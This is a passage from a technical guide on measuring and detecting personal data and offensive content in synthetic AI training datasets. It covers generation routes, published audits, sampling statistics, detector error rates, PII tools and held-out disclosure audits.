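If only the surname is new, anyone who attended the parade could recognise the patient. The teacher has no reason to refuse, since the hospital asked for fiction. The reviewer therefore needs to know which fields of the record the teacher was given and which it was instructed to change.

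If the hospital fine-tunes the teacher on its letters instead, a reviewer who reads only the prompts will see "Write a discharge letter" and miss that personal data can enter through the teacher's training. The creator should ask whoever supplied the teacher what they trained it on. The answer also shows whether the teacher's refusals need to be tested again.

A persona description specifies whom the teacher should write as, for example "a 34-year-old nurse in Leeds who distrusts banks". A made-up persona is unlikely to describe a particular person, but one taken from a customer file or a forum profile may describe a real person even without a name. Creators often reuse a persona across many rows, and each new row may add an opinion or an illness that the real person never had.

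Personas can also introduce offensive content. A teacher model will probably refuse to play someone whose description is openly racist. It is less likely to refuse a list of personas in which every cleaner comes from the same country, but a student model trained on the dataset could learn that stereotype.

### Text that the teacher supplies

Memorised text and invented contact details turn up in answers to ordinary requests, even when the input contains nothing sensitive. Recording which tasks require facts about real people and which formats require contact details lets later checks focus on those rows.

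A refusal can itself contain the problem. Suppose a user asks for a post accusing a named neighbour of theft, and the teacher answers:

> I can't help write a post saying that Dana Wrexley stole from the church collection.

A model can properly refuse a request and still repeat the name and the accusation in it. A refusal to write an insulting joke can also repeat the insult. If the dataset's creator deletes the prompt but keeps the response, the offending text is still there. If the creator counts every refusal as safe, that text may go unread.

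Datasets for safety training contain many refusals by design. A reviewer should check prompts and responses separately and record which rows contain refusals.

### Hateful text requested on purpose

Some creators want hateful text, usually to train a classifier that detects it. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) obtained toxic and hateful examples from Llama 3 70B Instruct, a chat model. They used the examples to train classifiers that separate toxic from acceptable comments and recognise text unlike the comments the classifiers were built for.

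The synthetic examples were good enough to help classifiers recognise unfamiliar text. In one test, that text came from a collection of toxic and harmless statements about minority groups. With each classifier set to recognise 95% of familiar comments correctly, the one trained on synthetic examples mistook 12.7% of the unfamiliar statements for familiar ones. The error rate was 4.8% for the classifier trained on the real collection and 84% to 93% for four methods that used neither kind of example. In a harder test involving hate speech and discrimination, the synthetic examples helped less, with an error rate of 66% compared with 51% for real ones.

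In *ToxiLab*, Hui, Guo and colleagues (2025) asked several openly available models for harmful text and found that safety training restricted what they could get. Some models refused frequently, and others often produced blunt, repetitive text. In one set of runs, 6% to 13% of the hateful samples were duplicates, compared with 1% to 5% of the harmless ones. Safety training may not be the only reason for the higher rate, since a narrow subject also leads to repetition.

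The two studies used different models and instructions, so they don't show which result is more typical, but they do show that a dataset creator can't tell whether a teacher model will write hateful text on request just from knowing it is refusal-trained. Frequent refusals also create a labelling problem, because a program that labels every response to a certain prompt as "hateful" will give refusals that label too.

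Deliberately hateful datasets can also contain personal data. Abbas and colleagues included readers' comments from news sites in their prompts, and some of these named real public figures. The creator should record where any such comments came from, what the hateful text is for, and which categories it covers. Each row needs to keep its label, because someone may later merge the dataset with ordinary training data.

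### The routes and the records to keep

A dataset may use several of these routes at once, and the creator should keep a separate record for each.

| Route | What it can carry | Whether refusals help | Record to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts from real users | Names, contact details, access tokens, intimate disclosures, abuse, jailbreaks | Not with the prompt; sometimes with the response | Source and version, earlier cleaning and audits, sampling rules, messages kept |
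| Documents to rewrite | Private details that the teacher does not recognise | Rarely | Source, rewriting instruction, a private link from each row to its original |
| Private records in the prompt | Facts that identify someone without a name | Rarely | Who supplied the records, permission to use them, fields the teacher saw |
| Private records used for fine-tuning | Memorised details; phantom disclosures | Little, and fine-tuning may weaken them | Training data, model version, results of a new refusal test |
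| Persona descriptions | Traits of real people; stereotypes | Mainly with openly hateful personas | Origin of each persona, rows that use it |
| Memorised text | Quotations, biographical facts, copied passages | Little in ordinary tasks | Teacher and version, tasks about real people |
| Invented identifiers | Phone numbers, addresses or emails that may belong to someone | Little | Formats that call for contact details, any rules for placeholders |
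| Refusals that repeat the request | Names, accusations, insults | No, because the refusal contains the text | Rows with refusals, whether the prompt remains |
| Harmful text requested on purpose | Hateful or explicit examples; names from source comments | Sometimes, depending on the teacher and the request | Purpose, categories, row labels, number of refusals |

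## Estimating how much is in the dataset

Published audits give a rough idea of how much personal data and offensive content to expect in a dataset. They don't replace a new measurement, because they count different things and the amount depends heavily on the prompts.

### Magpie: both turns from one model

In *Magpie*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) had Meta's Llama-3-Instruct models write both sides of several million conversations. Chat models read conversations in a fixed format, in which a marker opens the user's turn. The researchers sent the model only this marker, and it continued with a plausible user message, such as a question about what material to use for building a nest. They then sent that message to the model as an ordinary prompt and stored the answer.

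Magpie uses no seeds, documents or personas, so it is a favourable case for the view that text from a refusal-trained teacher needs little checking.

The 8-billion-parameter model generated the 3 million rows of Magpie-Air, and the 70-billion-parameter model generated the 1 million rows of Magpie-Pro. Xu and colleagues then checked both sets with Llama-Guard-2, a Meta model that classifies text as safe or unsafe and labels the type of harm. It classified under 1% of each set as unsafe.

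| Llama-Guard-2 category | Air (3 million rows) | Pro (1 million rows) |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.022%, about 660 rows | 0.015%, about 150 rows |
| Hate | 0.001%, about 30 rows | 0.001%, about 10 rows |
| Sexual content | 0.009%, about 270 rows | 0.011%, about 110 rows |
| Specialized advice | 0.636%, about 19,100 rows | 0.446%, about 4,500 rows |
| All unsafe categories added up | 0.87%, about 26,000 rows | 0.65%, about 6,500 rows |

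Around 70% of the flags were for specialized advice, meaning financial, medical or legal advice, or claims that something dangerous is safe. This is neither personal data nor offensive content, though it may matter to a creator. The hate figures are so small that rounding makes them imprecise, and 0.001% of Air could be anything from 15 to 45 rows.

Even so, one hate flag per 100,000 rows is good evidence that a refusal-trained teacher rarely writes hateful text when nobody asks for it. The privacy figure is much weaker evidence about personal data.

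### What the privacy and hate labels leave out

Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* defines Llama-Guard-2's privacy category as content with "sensitive, personal information about private individuals". An encyclopedia entry with a living politician's date of birth falls outside this definition, because the politician is a public figure. A customer email signed with a name and a phone number probably does too, since neither is especially sensitive. The 660 privacy flags therefore can't be used to estimate how many rows in Air contain personal data, or even how many contain a phone number.

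The hate category is also narrower than offensive content. It covers hatred based on characteristics such as race, religion or disability, as well as negative stereotypes. A row containing a vicious insult that involves neither would not count.

The judge, Llama-Guard-2, may also miss the same harmful content that the teacher misses, because Meta built it on Llama 3 and the two models come from the same family. Since models sometimes favour their own output, Xu and colleagues had Alibaba's Qwen-2-7B-Instruct repeat the quality and difficulty ratings for Air, and it rated the data even higher. That check did not cover safety, but a reviewer could check the safety labels in the same way by giving a sample of rows to an unrelated judge.

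The percentages are for the full sets. Xu and colleagues also offer several filtered versions, most of which keep the 300,000 longest responses that meet certain quality rules. Longer responses have more room for names, so anyone who publishes a filtered version should measure that version separately.

### Other audits

*Fixing It in Post* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) ran Llama-Guard-2 on two large public training sets. It flagged 2.6% of Tulu 3's roughly 940,000 rows (about 24,000) and 0.9% of SmolTalk's roughly 1.1 million (about 10,000). Part of the difference may be because Tulu 3 includes requests from real users, some of them from WildChat, and material written for safety training.

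Many of these flags seem to be false alarms. Djuhera and colleagues concluded that most flagged rows look benign, but they left a fuller safety analysis to later work. In one of their examples, the judge labelled a conversation about programming a casino game as a non-violent crime. Their labelling process, which also rated quality and difficulty, failed on up to 3% of rows. A reviewer should count these rows separately instead of assuming they are safe, because when the flag rate is below 3%, there could be more failures than flags.

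In *Private Seeds, Public LLMs*, Ma and Rajtmajer (2026) used Reddit posts about financial hardship as seeds for synthetic posts, then ran a PII detector on 1,000 synthetic samples per model. The detector found at least one hit in 0.5% to 1.2% of samples, depending on the model. Newer models such as GPT-4o-mini had lower rates than GPT-2, a 2019 model without refusal training.

Ma and Rajtmajer did not assume that every hit was a real person's data, so the share of samples with personal data could be lower than the hit rate. Before the detector ran, their method had already removed PII that matched fixed patterns, both from the seeds and from the finished text, so an uncleaned dataset built from similar seeds could well have more. The samples were also small. With 5 hits in 1,000, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 1.2%, and with 12 hits, from 0.6% to 2.1%. These ranges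 overlap, so chance could explain some of the difference between models.

The highest figure for offensive text comes from *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of models without safeguards. The researchers drew 500 responses from each of ten public datasets and had GPT-4o label each one toxic or benign. They also searched for 227 phrases typical of refusals.

| Type of dataset | Number of datasets | Average toxic responses in 500 | Average refusals in 500 |
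|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7 | 15 | 58 |
| Refusals removed | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Toxic on purpose | 2 | 376 | 96.5 |

Fifteen in 500 is 3%, which would be 30,000 rows in a million. But seven datasets are too few to represent synthetic datasets in general, and an average can hide one very bad set among several clean ones. The check also did not establish that refusal-trained models wrote all the responses.

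The deliberately toxic datasets contained more refusals than the ordinary ones, and the dataset with no refusals had the fewest toxic responses. There are too few datasets here to establish a general pattern, but a creator shouldn't treat a large number of refusals as a sign that a dataset is clean.

### Why the rates cannot be compared

These audits do not show that personal data is fifty times as common in Ma and Rajtmajer's samples as in Magpie. Ma and Rajtmajer's detector flagged PII, whereas Llama-Guard-2 flagged sensitive disclosures. The prompts, the teachers and the amount of earlier cleaning also differed.

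Counting identifiers can be especially misleading when the people are invented. *Privasis* (2026) presents a synthetic dataset of more than a million records, filled with made-up private details for research on privacy tools. A good PII detector should flag a very large share of the records, but the share containing personal data about real people might be close to zero. The paper reports that manual checks found no profile that matched a real person.

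The choice of judge can change the estimate tenfold on the same data. *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of image generators, ran four safety classifiers on the same 7.94 million training images, and they labelled 1.21%, 1.72%, 2.43% and 12.76% of them unsafe. Text classifiers may disagree more or less than this, but they also follow different policies, so a rate is hard to interpret without knowing which judge produced it and what categories it used.

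The share of rows with personal data also depends on row length. If phone numbers are equally common per page of text, a dataset of long conversations will have a higher share of rows with phone numbers than a dataset of short answers. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) proposes a report card that avoids this problem by giving the frequency of harmful content per million tokens, separately for each component of a dataset. Magpie-Air has about 1.28 billion tokens, so its 660 privacy flags come to roughly one per 2 million tokens. Someone who has to remove or fix rows still needs the row count, so it makes sense to record both the count and the rate per token.

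### How many rows to read

The most direct way to estimate a rate is to draw rows at random and read them. If a share *p* of the dataset is bad, the chance that *n* random rows contain no bad row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately

*p* = 3 / *n*

If a reviewer checks a random sample of n rows and finds no personal data or offensive content, the 95% upper bound on the share of bad rows is about 3/n. For 500 clean rows the bound is 0.6%, so a dataset of a million rows could still contain up to 6,000 bad ones. If it contained more, fewer than one 500-row sample in 20 would come out clean.

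| Rows read, none bad | 95% upper bound | Bad rows that could remain in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.6% | 6,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

One bad row in a sample of 500 raises the upper bound on the dataset's rate of bad rows to about 0.95%, and three raise it to about 1.5%. A reviewer who finds a bad row should not delete it and then report a clean sample, because that row is evidence about the rows nobody read.

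The formula assumes that the reviewer recognises every bad row. If the reviewer notices only 80% of them, 500 rows count as 400, and the bound rises to 0.75%. The formula also assumes that the rows are independent. If the teacher wrote ten variations of each seed, 500 rows come from 50 seeds and give much less information than 500 rows from 500 seeds. The formula is needed only for samples, so it doesn't apply when someone carefully reads all 500 items of HumanTime-500, because there are no unread rows to estimate.

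A small sample reveals little about rare content. If the hate rate in Magpie really is 0.001%, a reviewer who reads 500 random rows has a 99.5% chance of seeing no hateful content. They would have to read about 100,000 rows to expect one hateful row.

A similar problem arises when comparing two datasets of different sizes. *Synthetic Longitudinal Case Notes for Human Services* (2026) checked 3,137 synthetic case notes for phrases copied from 63,142 real ones. Of the 210,039 distinct ten-token phrases in the synthetic notes, 13 also appeared in the real notes. A smaller set of 162 notes, made with a simpler method, had 10,419 phrases and no matches. At the first set's rate, one would expect only 0.6 matches in that many phrases, so finding none is no evidence that the simpler method copies less.

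### Rare content and false alarms

Few creators can read 30,000 rows, so most will run a detector over the whole dataset. Because precision falls when bad rows are rare, most of the flags may be wrong even with a very good detector.

Suppose a dataset has a million rows, of which 1,000 are bad. The detector has a recall of 95% and wrongly flags 1% of clean rows (its false-positive rate).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
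|---|---|---|---|
| Bad rows | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Clean rows | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| All rows | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 flags are correct, a precision of 8.7%. Reporting the flag rate as the amount of bad content would overstate it elevenfold. But if a reviewer read 20 flagged rows, found 18 of them harmless and dismissed the rest, hundreds of bad rows would stay in the dataset.

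Real detectors often do worse than this one on their developers' tests. NVIDIA's page for Llama Guard 4, a later Meta judge, lists a recall of 69% and a false-positive rate of 11% for English text. At those rates, the judge would raise 690 correct flags and 109,890 false ones on the same dataset, a precision of 0.6%. Such tests probably contain many borderline cases, though, so it may raise fewer false alarms on ordinary text.

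### Recovering the true rate

A reviewer who knows a detector's error rates can work back from the flag rate to the true rate. Flags come from bad rows that the detector catches and from clean rows that it wrongly flags:

flag rate = true rate × recall + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate

Rearranging gives

true rate = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

In the example, the flag rate is 1.094%. Subtracting 1% leaves 0.094%, and dividing this by 94% gives 0.1%, or 1,000 rows, which is the correct number.

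The formula is very sensitive to the false-positive rate when bad rows are rare. If the reviewer used a rate of 0.9% instead of 1%, the estimate would double to about 2,060 rows, and at 1.1% it would be slightly below zero. Measuring a false-positive rate of 1% to within a tenth of a percentage point takes about 38,000 rows that are known to be clean, which is more work than most creators plan to do.

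The reviewer has to measure the judge's error rates on rows like those in the dataset, because the rates from a developer's test can be very different. The model card for Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B* lists a false-positive rate of 8.1% for Llama-Guard-2 on an internal English test, but Llama-Guard-2 flagged only 0.87% of Magpie-Air in total. Putting 8.1% into the formula would give a negative number of unsafe rows, so the judge must have wrongly flagged a much smaller share of the safe rows in Magpie-Air than in Meta's test.

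For rare content, it is usually easier to read a random sample of the flagged rows, which doesn't require an estimate of the false-positive rate. In the example, a reviewer who reads 500 of the 10,940 flagged rows will find about 43 bad ones. This suggests that around 950 of the flagged rows are bad, give or take roughly 270.

The number of missed rows is harder to estimate, because the 989,060 rows that the detector did not flag include only 50 bad ones. Reading 3,000 of these rows and finding nothing would show only that fewer than about 1,000 are bad. The reviewer can instead estimate recall by adding known bad rows to a test copy and counting how many the detector flags, as long as the added rows resemble naturally occurring ones.

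### Sampling by language, task and source

A simple random sample contains few rows in the dataset's less common languages. Djuhera and colleagues found that the Tulu set is about 95% English, 1.5% Russian and 1.1% Chinese, so a random sample of 500 rows would have only seven or eight in Russian. If all seven were clean, up to 35% of the Russian rows could still be bad.

Bad content is also likely to be concentrated in certain parts of a dataset, such as customer emails and prompts from real users. In SmolTalk, requests for information had the highest flag rate, at 2.6%, almost three times the overall rate. Djuhera and colleagues thought this was probably due to over-cautious labelling. A reviewer can check that only by reading enough rows of that type.

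Detectors' error rates vary by language and task. On Meta's tests, Llama-Guard-2's false-positive rate was 0.1% in Spanish, 6.2% in German and 7.8% in Thai. For conversations in which a model runs code, it was 67%. Applying the English error rate to a whole multilingual dataset could overstate or understate the amount of offensive content in the data for a given language.

The solution is to divide the dataset into groups by language, task and source, and to draw a separate random sample from each. Suppose a million-row dataset has three groups, and a reviewer reads 500 rows from each:

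| Group | Rows in group | Bad rows in 500 | Estimated bad rows in group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and code, in English | 900,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Letters and emails, in English | 80,000 | 10 | 1,600 |
| Letters and emails, in Italian | 20,000 | 25 | 1,000 |

The estimate for the whole dataset is 2,600 bad rows, or 0.26%. The reviewer has to weight each group by its size, as in the table, because averaging the three sample rates would give 2.3%, about nine times too high. A single random sample of 500 rows would have had a 27% chance of containing no bad rows, and the reviewer would probably not have noticed that Italian letters are the worst group.

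The estimate for mathematics and code is zero, but its upper bound is 0.6%, so as many as 5,400 of the 900,000 rows could be bad. That is more than the estimate for both groups of letters together. If the total matters most, the reviewer's next hours are best spent reading more of the mathematics and code, but the letters are the better place to start finding and fixing bad rows.

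## Finding personal data and telling real people from invented ones

Personal data is easiest to find when it has a fixed format, so most creators start with fast pattern searches and use slower methods for what those miss. Even a very good detector only shows that a row appears to contain a name or number. In synthetic text, it is often harder to tell whether that name or number belongs to a real person.

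Suppose a refusal-trained teacher wrote this email for a dataset of customer messages:

> Hello, it's Ewan Starling, one of the vets in Ostrelby. Order 4000 1234 5678 9011 hasn't arrived. Please call 07700 900417 or write to ewan.starling@example.com. I can't drive to the depot until my new hip heals.

### Patterns and checksums

A pattern describes the shape of a string, such as some characters, an @ sign and a domain name. Searching for a pattern takes very little computing power, even on millions of rows, and would find the email address here. Whether it finds the phone number depends on how strict the pattern is. When Luo, Chen and colleagues collected phone numbers for their study of memorised contact details, they accepted only numbers with a plus sign and a country code, which removed many false matches. Their pattern would miss 07700 900417. A pattern that accepts any eleven digits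 would find it, but would also match many part numbers.

The order number has 16 digits, like most payment cards, so a search pattern for card numbers would flag it. Card numbers can be tested with a check called the Luhn checksum. It doubles every second digit, moving left from the second-to-last, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds up all the digits. The total for a valid card number is a multiple of 10. The order number's total is 54, so it isn't a card number. About one in ten random numbers also passes the check.

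Checksums are especially useful for synthetic text, because a model that invents a card number will often get the checksum wrong, which means the number can't be anyone's. But it is better to apply them after detection than to make them a condition of it. In *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, an October 2026 paper from Cisco, Hsu and Berlin flag anything that the text presents as a card number and leave the checksum to a later step. Validity rules differ between countries and change over time, and a strict check would also throw out partly masked numbers that someone may want to review.

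Several patterns can also match the same text. Rajgarhia, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation Study of Hybrid Methods for Multilingual PII Detection*, describe a rule for ages that matches the "24" in "24 Lincoln Avenue", and strings of digits that fit several kinds of ID. They wrote separate patterns for 13 locales, including Poland, Vietnam and Brazil, and used GPT-4o to find names, addresses, usernames and passwords. GPT-4o then chose between competing labels and checked whether short numbers made sense in context.

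The combined system found 60.5% of the personal details in the test texts, compared with 43.7% for GPT-4o alone and 36.2% for models that recognise names. The test counted a detail as found only if the system marked its exact start and end, and the name-recognition models covered few of the 300 or so categories, so the comparison puts them at a disadvantage. The gain over GPT-4o is still a good reason to run patterns as well, even if one can afford to have a language model read every row.

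### Named-entity recognition

Named-entity recognition (NER) uses a model trained to mark the names of people, organisations and places. In the email it should mark "Ewan Starling" and "Ostrelby". Small NER models run on an ordinary processor. They miss phone numbers and don't label a hip operation as health information. They also mark the names of both real customers and characters in novels, without distinguishing between them.

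How reliable NER is also depends on the language. Luo, Chen and colleagues used one multilingual NER model for ten widely spoken languages, but had a large language model extract names in languages without a reliable NER model.

Presidio, the tool that WildChat's publishers used, combines NER with patterns. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 1,000 synthetic records in 25 languages, labelled with 51 kinds of personal information. Presidio found 23% of the details that were written out in full and only 2% of partial ones, such as "J. Smith" or the last four digits of an ID number. It has no rule for many of the 51 kinds, so these figures understate how well it detects the emails and phone numbers it was built to find. Still, they show that a clean Presidio report is weak evidence that a multilingual dataset contains no personal data.

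### Trained PII detectors

A trained PII detector learns from texts with labelled personal details, and it uses the surrounding words as well as the string itself. OpenAI's Privacy Filter is a recent example that anyone can download and run on a laptop. It estimates how likely each token is to begin, continue or end a detail in each of eight categories, such as private names, addresses and passwords. It then chooses the most plausible sequence of labels for the whole text, so that a phone number is marked as a single detail.

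In *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*, De Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026) measured how much the filter depends on context. The filter found 92% of phone numbers that came after a clue such as "my home landline number", 57% of those that came before the clue, and 32% of those with no clue. The words "Please call" should therefore help the filter find Ewan Starling's number. If a dataset stores phone numbers in a separate column, the creator should add the column's name to the text before running the filter.

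The filter's definition of personal information is narrower than the legal one. It is meant to ignore placeholders and flag details of private people, so it may leave much of an encyclopedia entry on a living politician unflagged. De Bourcy and colleagues warn that it can miss uncommon names and initials and sometimes flags sample passwords and other made-up strings. They describe it as one layer of protection, not a guarantee that text is anonymous.

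Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, tested the filter on 32 public benchmarks. The results varied widely:

| Benchmark | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| General synthetic PII (AI4Privacy) | 86% | 85% |
| Customer support, in English | 46% | 84% |
| Financial documents, in English | 64% | 49% |
| Medical consultations | 32% | 82% |

For customer emails, a creator might expect the filter to find most personal details, but about half of its flags to be wrong. The low precision on medical text is partly due to the benchmark, which labels only details about the person asking the question and so counts flagging someone else's name as an error. Across the benchmarks, the filter did best on email addresses and phone numbers and worst on people's names.

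Uppala also found that the filter recognised almost no names in Persian or Ukrainian, and advises against using it for text in non-Latin scripts. That advice may be too pessimistic, because the names came from a general NER benchmark, while the filter is meant to find private people in everyday text. On synthetic personal details, de Bourcy and colleagues measured recall of 89% in Russian and 86% in Arabic. In another of their tests, which put a clue before each detail, recall was 96% in English but 72% to 82% in eleven other languages. A creator with Ukrainian customer emails should test the filter on some of them, since neither study tested it on such emails.

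Fine-tuning on a few hundred labelled rows can improve detection a great deal. Uppala fine-tuned an older multilingual model, XLM-RoBERTa, which outperformed the unmodified Privacy Filter after about 500 examples of general English text, 1,000 of medical text, and 100 of customer-support messages in French, German or Spanish. Someone who has already labelled several hundred letters and emails to estimate the amount of personal data can reuse them for fine-tuning, as long as they keep some back for testing.

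### Setting the threshold on ordinary text

A detector scores each possible piece of personal data, and the dataset's creator chooses the score at which to flag it. PII benchmarks are a poor guide to that choice because they contain so much PII. In a Russian benchmark described in *GLiNER Guard* (2026), 79% of the examples contain some. The share is far lower in most synthetic datasets, so false alarms matter much more.

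Hsu and Berlin set their detection thresholds using 100,000 real conversations from WildChat. For each category of personal data, they chose the lowest threshold at which a detector wrongly flagged that category in at most 0.1% of conversations. They then measured recall on two benchmarks, AI4Privacy and Nemotron-PII, and compared their own detector with Privacy Filter and two versions of GLiNER, a model that looks for whatever categories the user names.

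The new detector had the highest recall in 11 of 14 comparisons. On AI4Privacy it found 98% of credit card numbers, while the GLiNER models found 69% and 57%. Privacy Filter did better on phone numbers, finding 95% to the new detector's 90%. The new detector was much weaker in Hindi and Telugu than in the six European languages tested.

These results depend heavily on what counts as a correct label. Hsu and Berlin wrote a detailed definition for each category and had GPT-5 Mini relabel 77 public datasets, about 1.12 million examples, to train their detector. They relabelled the benchmarks the same way. AI4Privacy had labelled the code in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as a passport number, although nothing in the sentence suggests a passport. For five kinds of ID and card number, 59% to 86% of all positive labels appeared only in the original version.

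The new detector still led in 9 of 14 comparisons when scored against the original labels, but its recall fell from 97% to 74% for passport numbers and from 92% to 24% for social security numbers. Two other language models reviewed a sample of the labels removed under the new definitions and agreed with about 70% of the removals. So the new labels seem better than the old ones but far from perfect, and they favour a detector trained on the same definitions.

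The detector covers 12 categories, all structured identifiers such as emails, phone numbers and tax numbers. It would not flag the name "Ewan Starling", so it can replace a set of patterns but not NER. But on one high-end graphics processor, it handled about 60 WildChat conversations a second, compared with 6 for Privacy Filter. At those speeds, a million similar rows would take under five hours with the new detector and almost two days with Privacy Filter.

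A false-positive rate of 0.1% applies to each category separately, so with 12 categories, a million rows could produce up to 12,000 false flags. A creator can run the same calibration on rows from the dataset itself, after reading enough of them to know which are clean.

### Language models that read the context

A creator can also give each row to a large language model and ask for every detail that could identify someone or reveal something sensitive. A capable model would probably list everything the other methods find in the email, plus Ewan Starling's hip operation.

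Vats and colleagues compared two such models with three smaller tools. Their main measure, F1, combines precision and recall into one score between 0 and 1 and is low if either is low. They also measured recall on highly sensitive details, such as health, religion, criminal records and dates of birth.

| Detector | F1 | Recall on highly sensitive details |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 0.20 | 7% |
| GLiNER | 0.32 | 42% |
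| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 0.51 | 57% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.60 | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.64 | 77% |

Even the best of these models missed almost a quarter of the most sensitive details, though newer ones may well do better. Privacy Filter's 57% is less impressive than it looks, because much of it comes from ID and account numbers, and the filter has no category for religion. A language model wrote the test records, and human annotators did not always agree on which details were highly sensitive, so the ranking of the detectors is probably more reliable than the exact percentages.

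Large models aren't always better at finding personal data. In Uppala's tests, GPT-4o had a higher F1 score than Privacy Filter on medical consultations (0.70 against 0.46) but a lower one on AI4Privacy (0.54 against 0.86). Uppala suggests that GPT-4o often got the exact boundaries of a detail wrong, which matters for masking but less for deciding which rows to read. Rajgarhia and colleagues found that GPT-4o sometimes reported details that weren't in the text. A program can catch those errors by searching the row for each reported string.

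This is the most expensive of the four methods, since it takes a model call for every row. If the rows may contain real records, a model on the creator's own machines is safer, because sending the rows to an outside company discloses those records. It usually makes sense to run pattern matching and a trained detector on the whole dataset, and to use a language model for letters, emails, biographies and a random sample of the rows that the other tools didn't flag.

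### People identifiable from harmless details

If a program removes every name and number from the email, this remains:

> One of the vets in Ostrelby can't drive to the depot until a new hip heals.

Like the sentence about the island's head teacher, this can identify someone without naming them. If Ostrelby is a real town with four vets, and only one has just had a hip replaced, many of that vet's customers will know who it is. *CAMP* (2026), on protecting privacy in long conversations, notes that the detection methods used before NER work well on well-formatted PII but have trouble with such implicit identifiers. Privacy Filter is designed to leave a lot of this context in place.

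A language model can flag that a job, a town and an operation might together identify someone, but it probably can't accurately count the people in the town with that job. A reviewer has to judge that, for example by listing the details in a suspicious row and asking how many people could fit all of them. If the answer might be one, the row needs the same care as one with a full name.

The details may also be spread across different rows. *PANORAMA* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2025) is a dataset of fictional people built to study this kind of problem. A model wrote each person's social media posts, reviews and adverts, often under different usernames, but with enough recurring facts to link the texts. As with linked WildChat conversations, a detector that reads one row at a time would miss the connection. If several rows share a persona, a seed or a source record, the reviewer should read them together.

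### Where a flagged number came from

When a detector flags 07700 900417 in a synthetic email, the teacher may have invented the number or copied it from a seed, a private record or its training data. An invented number may belong to nobody, or it may happen to match one that somebody uses. The text looks the same in each case, so even a better detector can't tell these cases apart.

A creator who has the source records can search them for every flagged string. A match may be a real leak or a phantom disclosure, which would have occurred even without that person's record. *Phantoms and Disclosures* (Amin, Das and colleagues, Google, June 2026) found that phantom disclosures are common and gives a way to measure them.

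They give three reasons for phantoms. The generator may have learned general features of the records, such as a common area code, which makes any number from that area more likely to appear. It may already have been able to produce numbers in the right format. Or the person's details may have been in the underlying model's pre-training data. In that third case, the match is a phantom because it didn't come from the creator's records, but the model still copied a real person's details.

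### The held-out audit

The method uses a control group. Before generating anything, the auditor randomly assigns each source record to one of two groups, with equal probability in these experiments. The generator receives only the first group, the training records, while the second is held out. The auditor then searches the synthetic text for information from both groups. Matches with the held-out records must be phantoms, because the generator never received those records. The number of these matches shows how many phantoms to expect among the matches with training records.

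Amin and colleagues look for three classes of disclosure, in each case counting only information that is rare in the source records:

- **PII leakage:** a name, number or other identifier from a record appears in the synthetic text. They found identifiers with Google's commercial PII detector and, in the main tests, counted those that belonged to only one record.
- **Regurgitation:** a word sequence from a record appears verbatim. They used sequences of 11 to 20 words.
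- **Semantic reconstruction:** a synthetic text has nearly the same meaning as an unusual record, even if the wording differs. They converted every text to a list of 768 numbers representing its meaning and measured how close the lists were.

The zero-learning test asks whether the results are consistent with a generator whose output doesn't depend on its source records at all. If so, each record with a match was as likely to be in one group as the other, and about half the matches should be with training records. The auditor rejects zero learning if the number of training matches reaches

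*M*/2 + √(½ × ln(1/α) × Σ*d*ᵢ²)

*M* is the total number of matches, *d*ᵢ is the number that involve record *i*, and α is the accepted risk of a false alarm, set at 5%. The sum of squares stops one heavily copied record from counting as a lot of independent evidence. One match from each of ten records adds 10 to the sum, while ten matches from one record add 100.

Amin and colleagues audited three ways of generating data. For rewriting, they told Gemini 3 Flash to rewrite each record without PII or copied sentences. For fine-tuning, they trained a small open model, Gemma 3 1B, on the records and generated 100,000 new ones. They then repeated the fine-tuning with differential privacy, a method that adds noise during training to limit how much any one record can affect the model. The PII results were as follows:

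| Method | Source records | Training matches | Held-out matches | Zero learning rejected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | LinkedIn job postings | 116 | 5 | Yes |
| Rewriting | Panorama | 37 | 2 | Yes |
| Rewriting | Finance | 17 | 14 | No |
| Rewriting | Panorama+ | 1 | 1 | No |
| Fine-tuning | Finance | 492 | 271 | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | Panorama+ | 356 | 230 | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | Panorama | 39 | 16 | Yes |
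| Fine-tuning with differential privacy | Finance | 15 | 11 | No |
| Fine-tuning with differential privacy | Panorama | 1 | 2 | No |
| Fine-tuning with differential privacy | Panorama+ | 0 | 0 | No |

Panorama is Selvam and Ghosh's dataset, and Panorama+ contains the structured profiles on which it is based. Rewritten tweets and New York Times comments contained too few rare identifiers to give a result on personally identifiable information (PII).

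The clearest example of personal data carrying over is in the job postings, where Gemini reproduced 116 rare identifiers from the training records despite instructions to leave out PII. Only 5 identifiers matched the held-out records, so coincidence explains very few of the 116.

Amin and colleagues report that 271 of the fine-tuned Finance model's 763 PII matches, or 36%, were phantoms, but they count only matches with held-out records. Some of the other 492, which match training records, are phantoms too. The held-out and training sets were about the same size, so there were probably around 271 phantoms in each. That would make roughly 540 of the 763 matches phantoms, or 71%, and leave about 220 that occurred because the model had trained on the record. A creator who searched only the training records would find 492 matches, and more than half of them would probably have occurred even if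 the model had not trained on those records.

The hypothesis of zero learning can still be rejected for Finance. Without learning, one would expect about 382 of the 763 matches to come from training records, and the paper's figures imply a rejection threshold of about 423. The actual number was 492.

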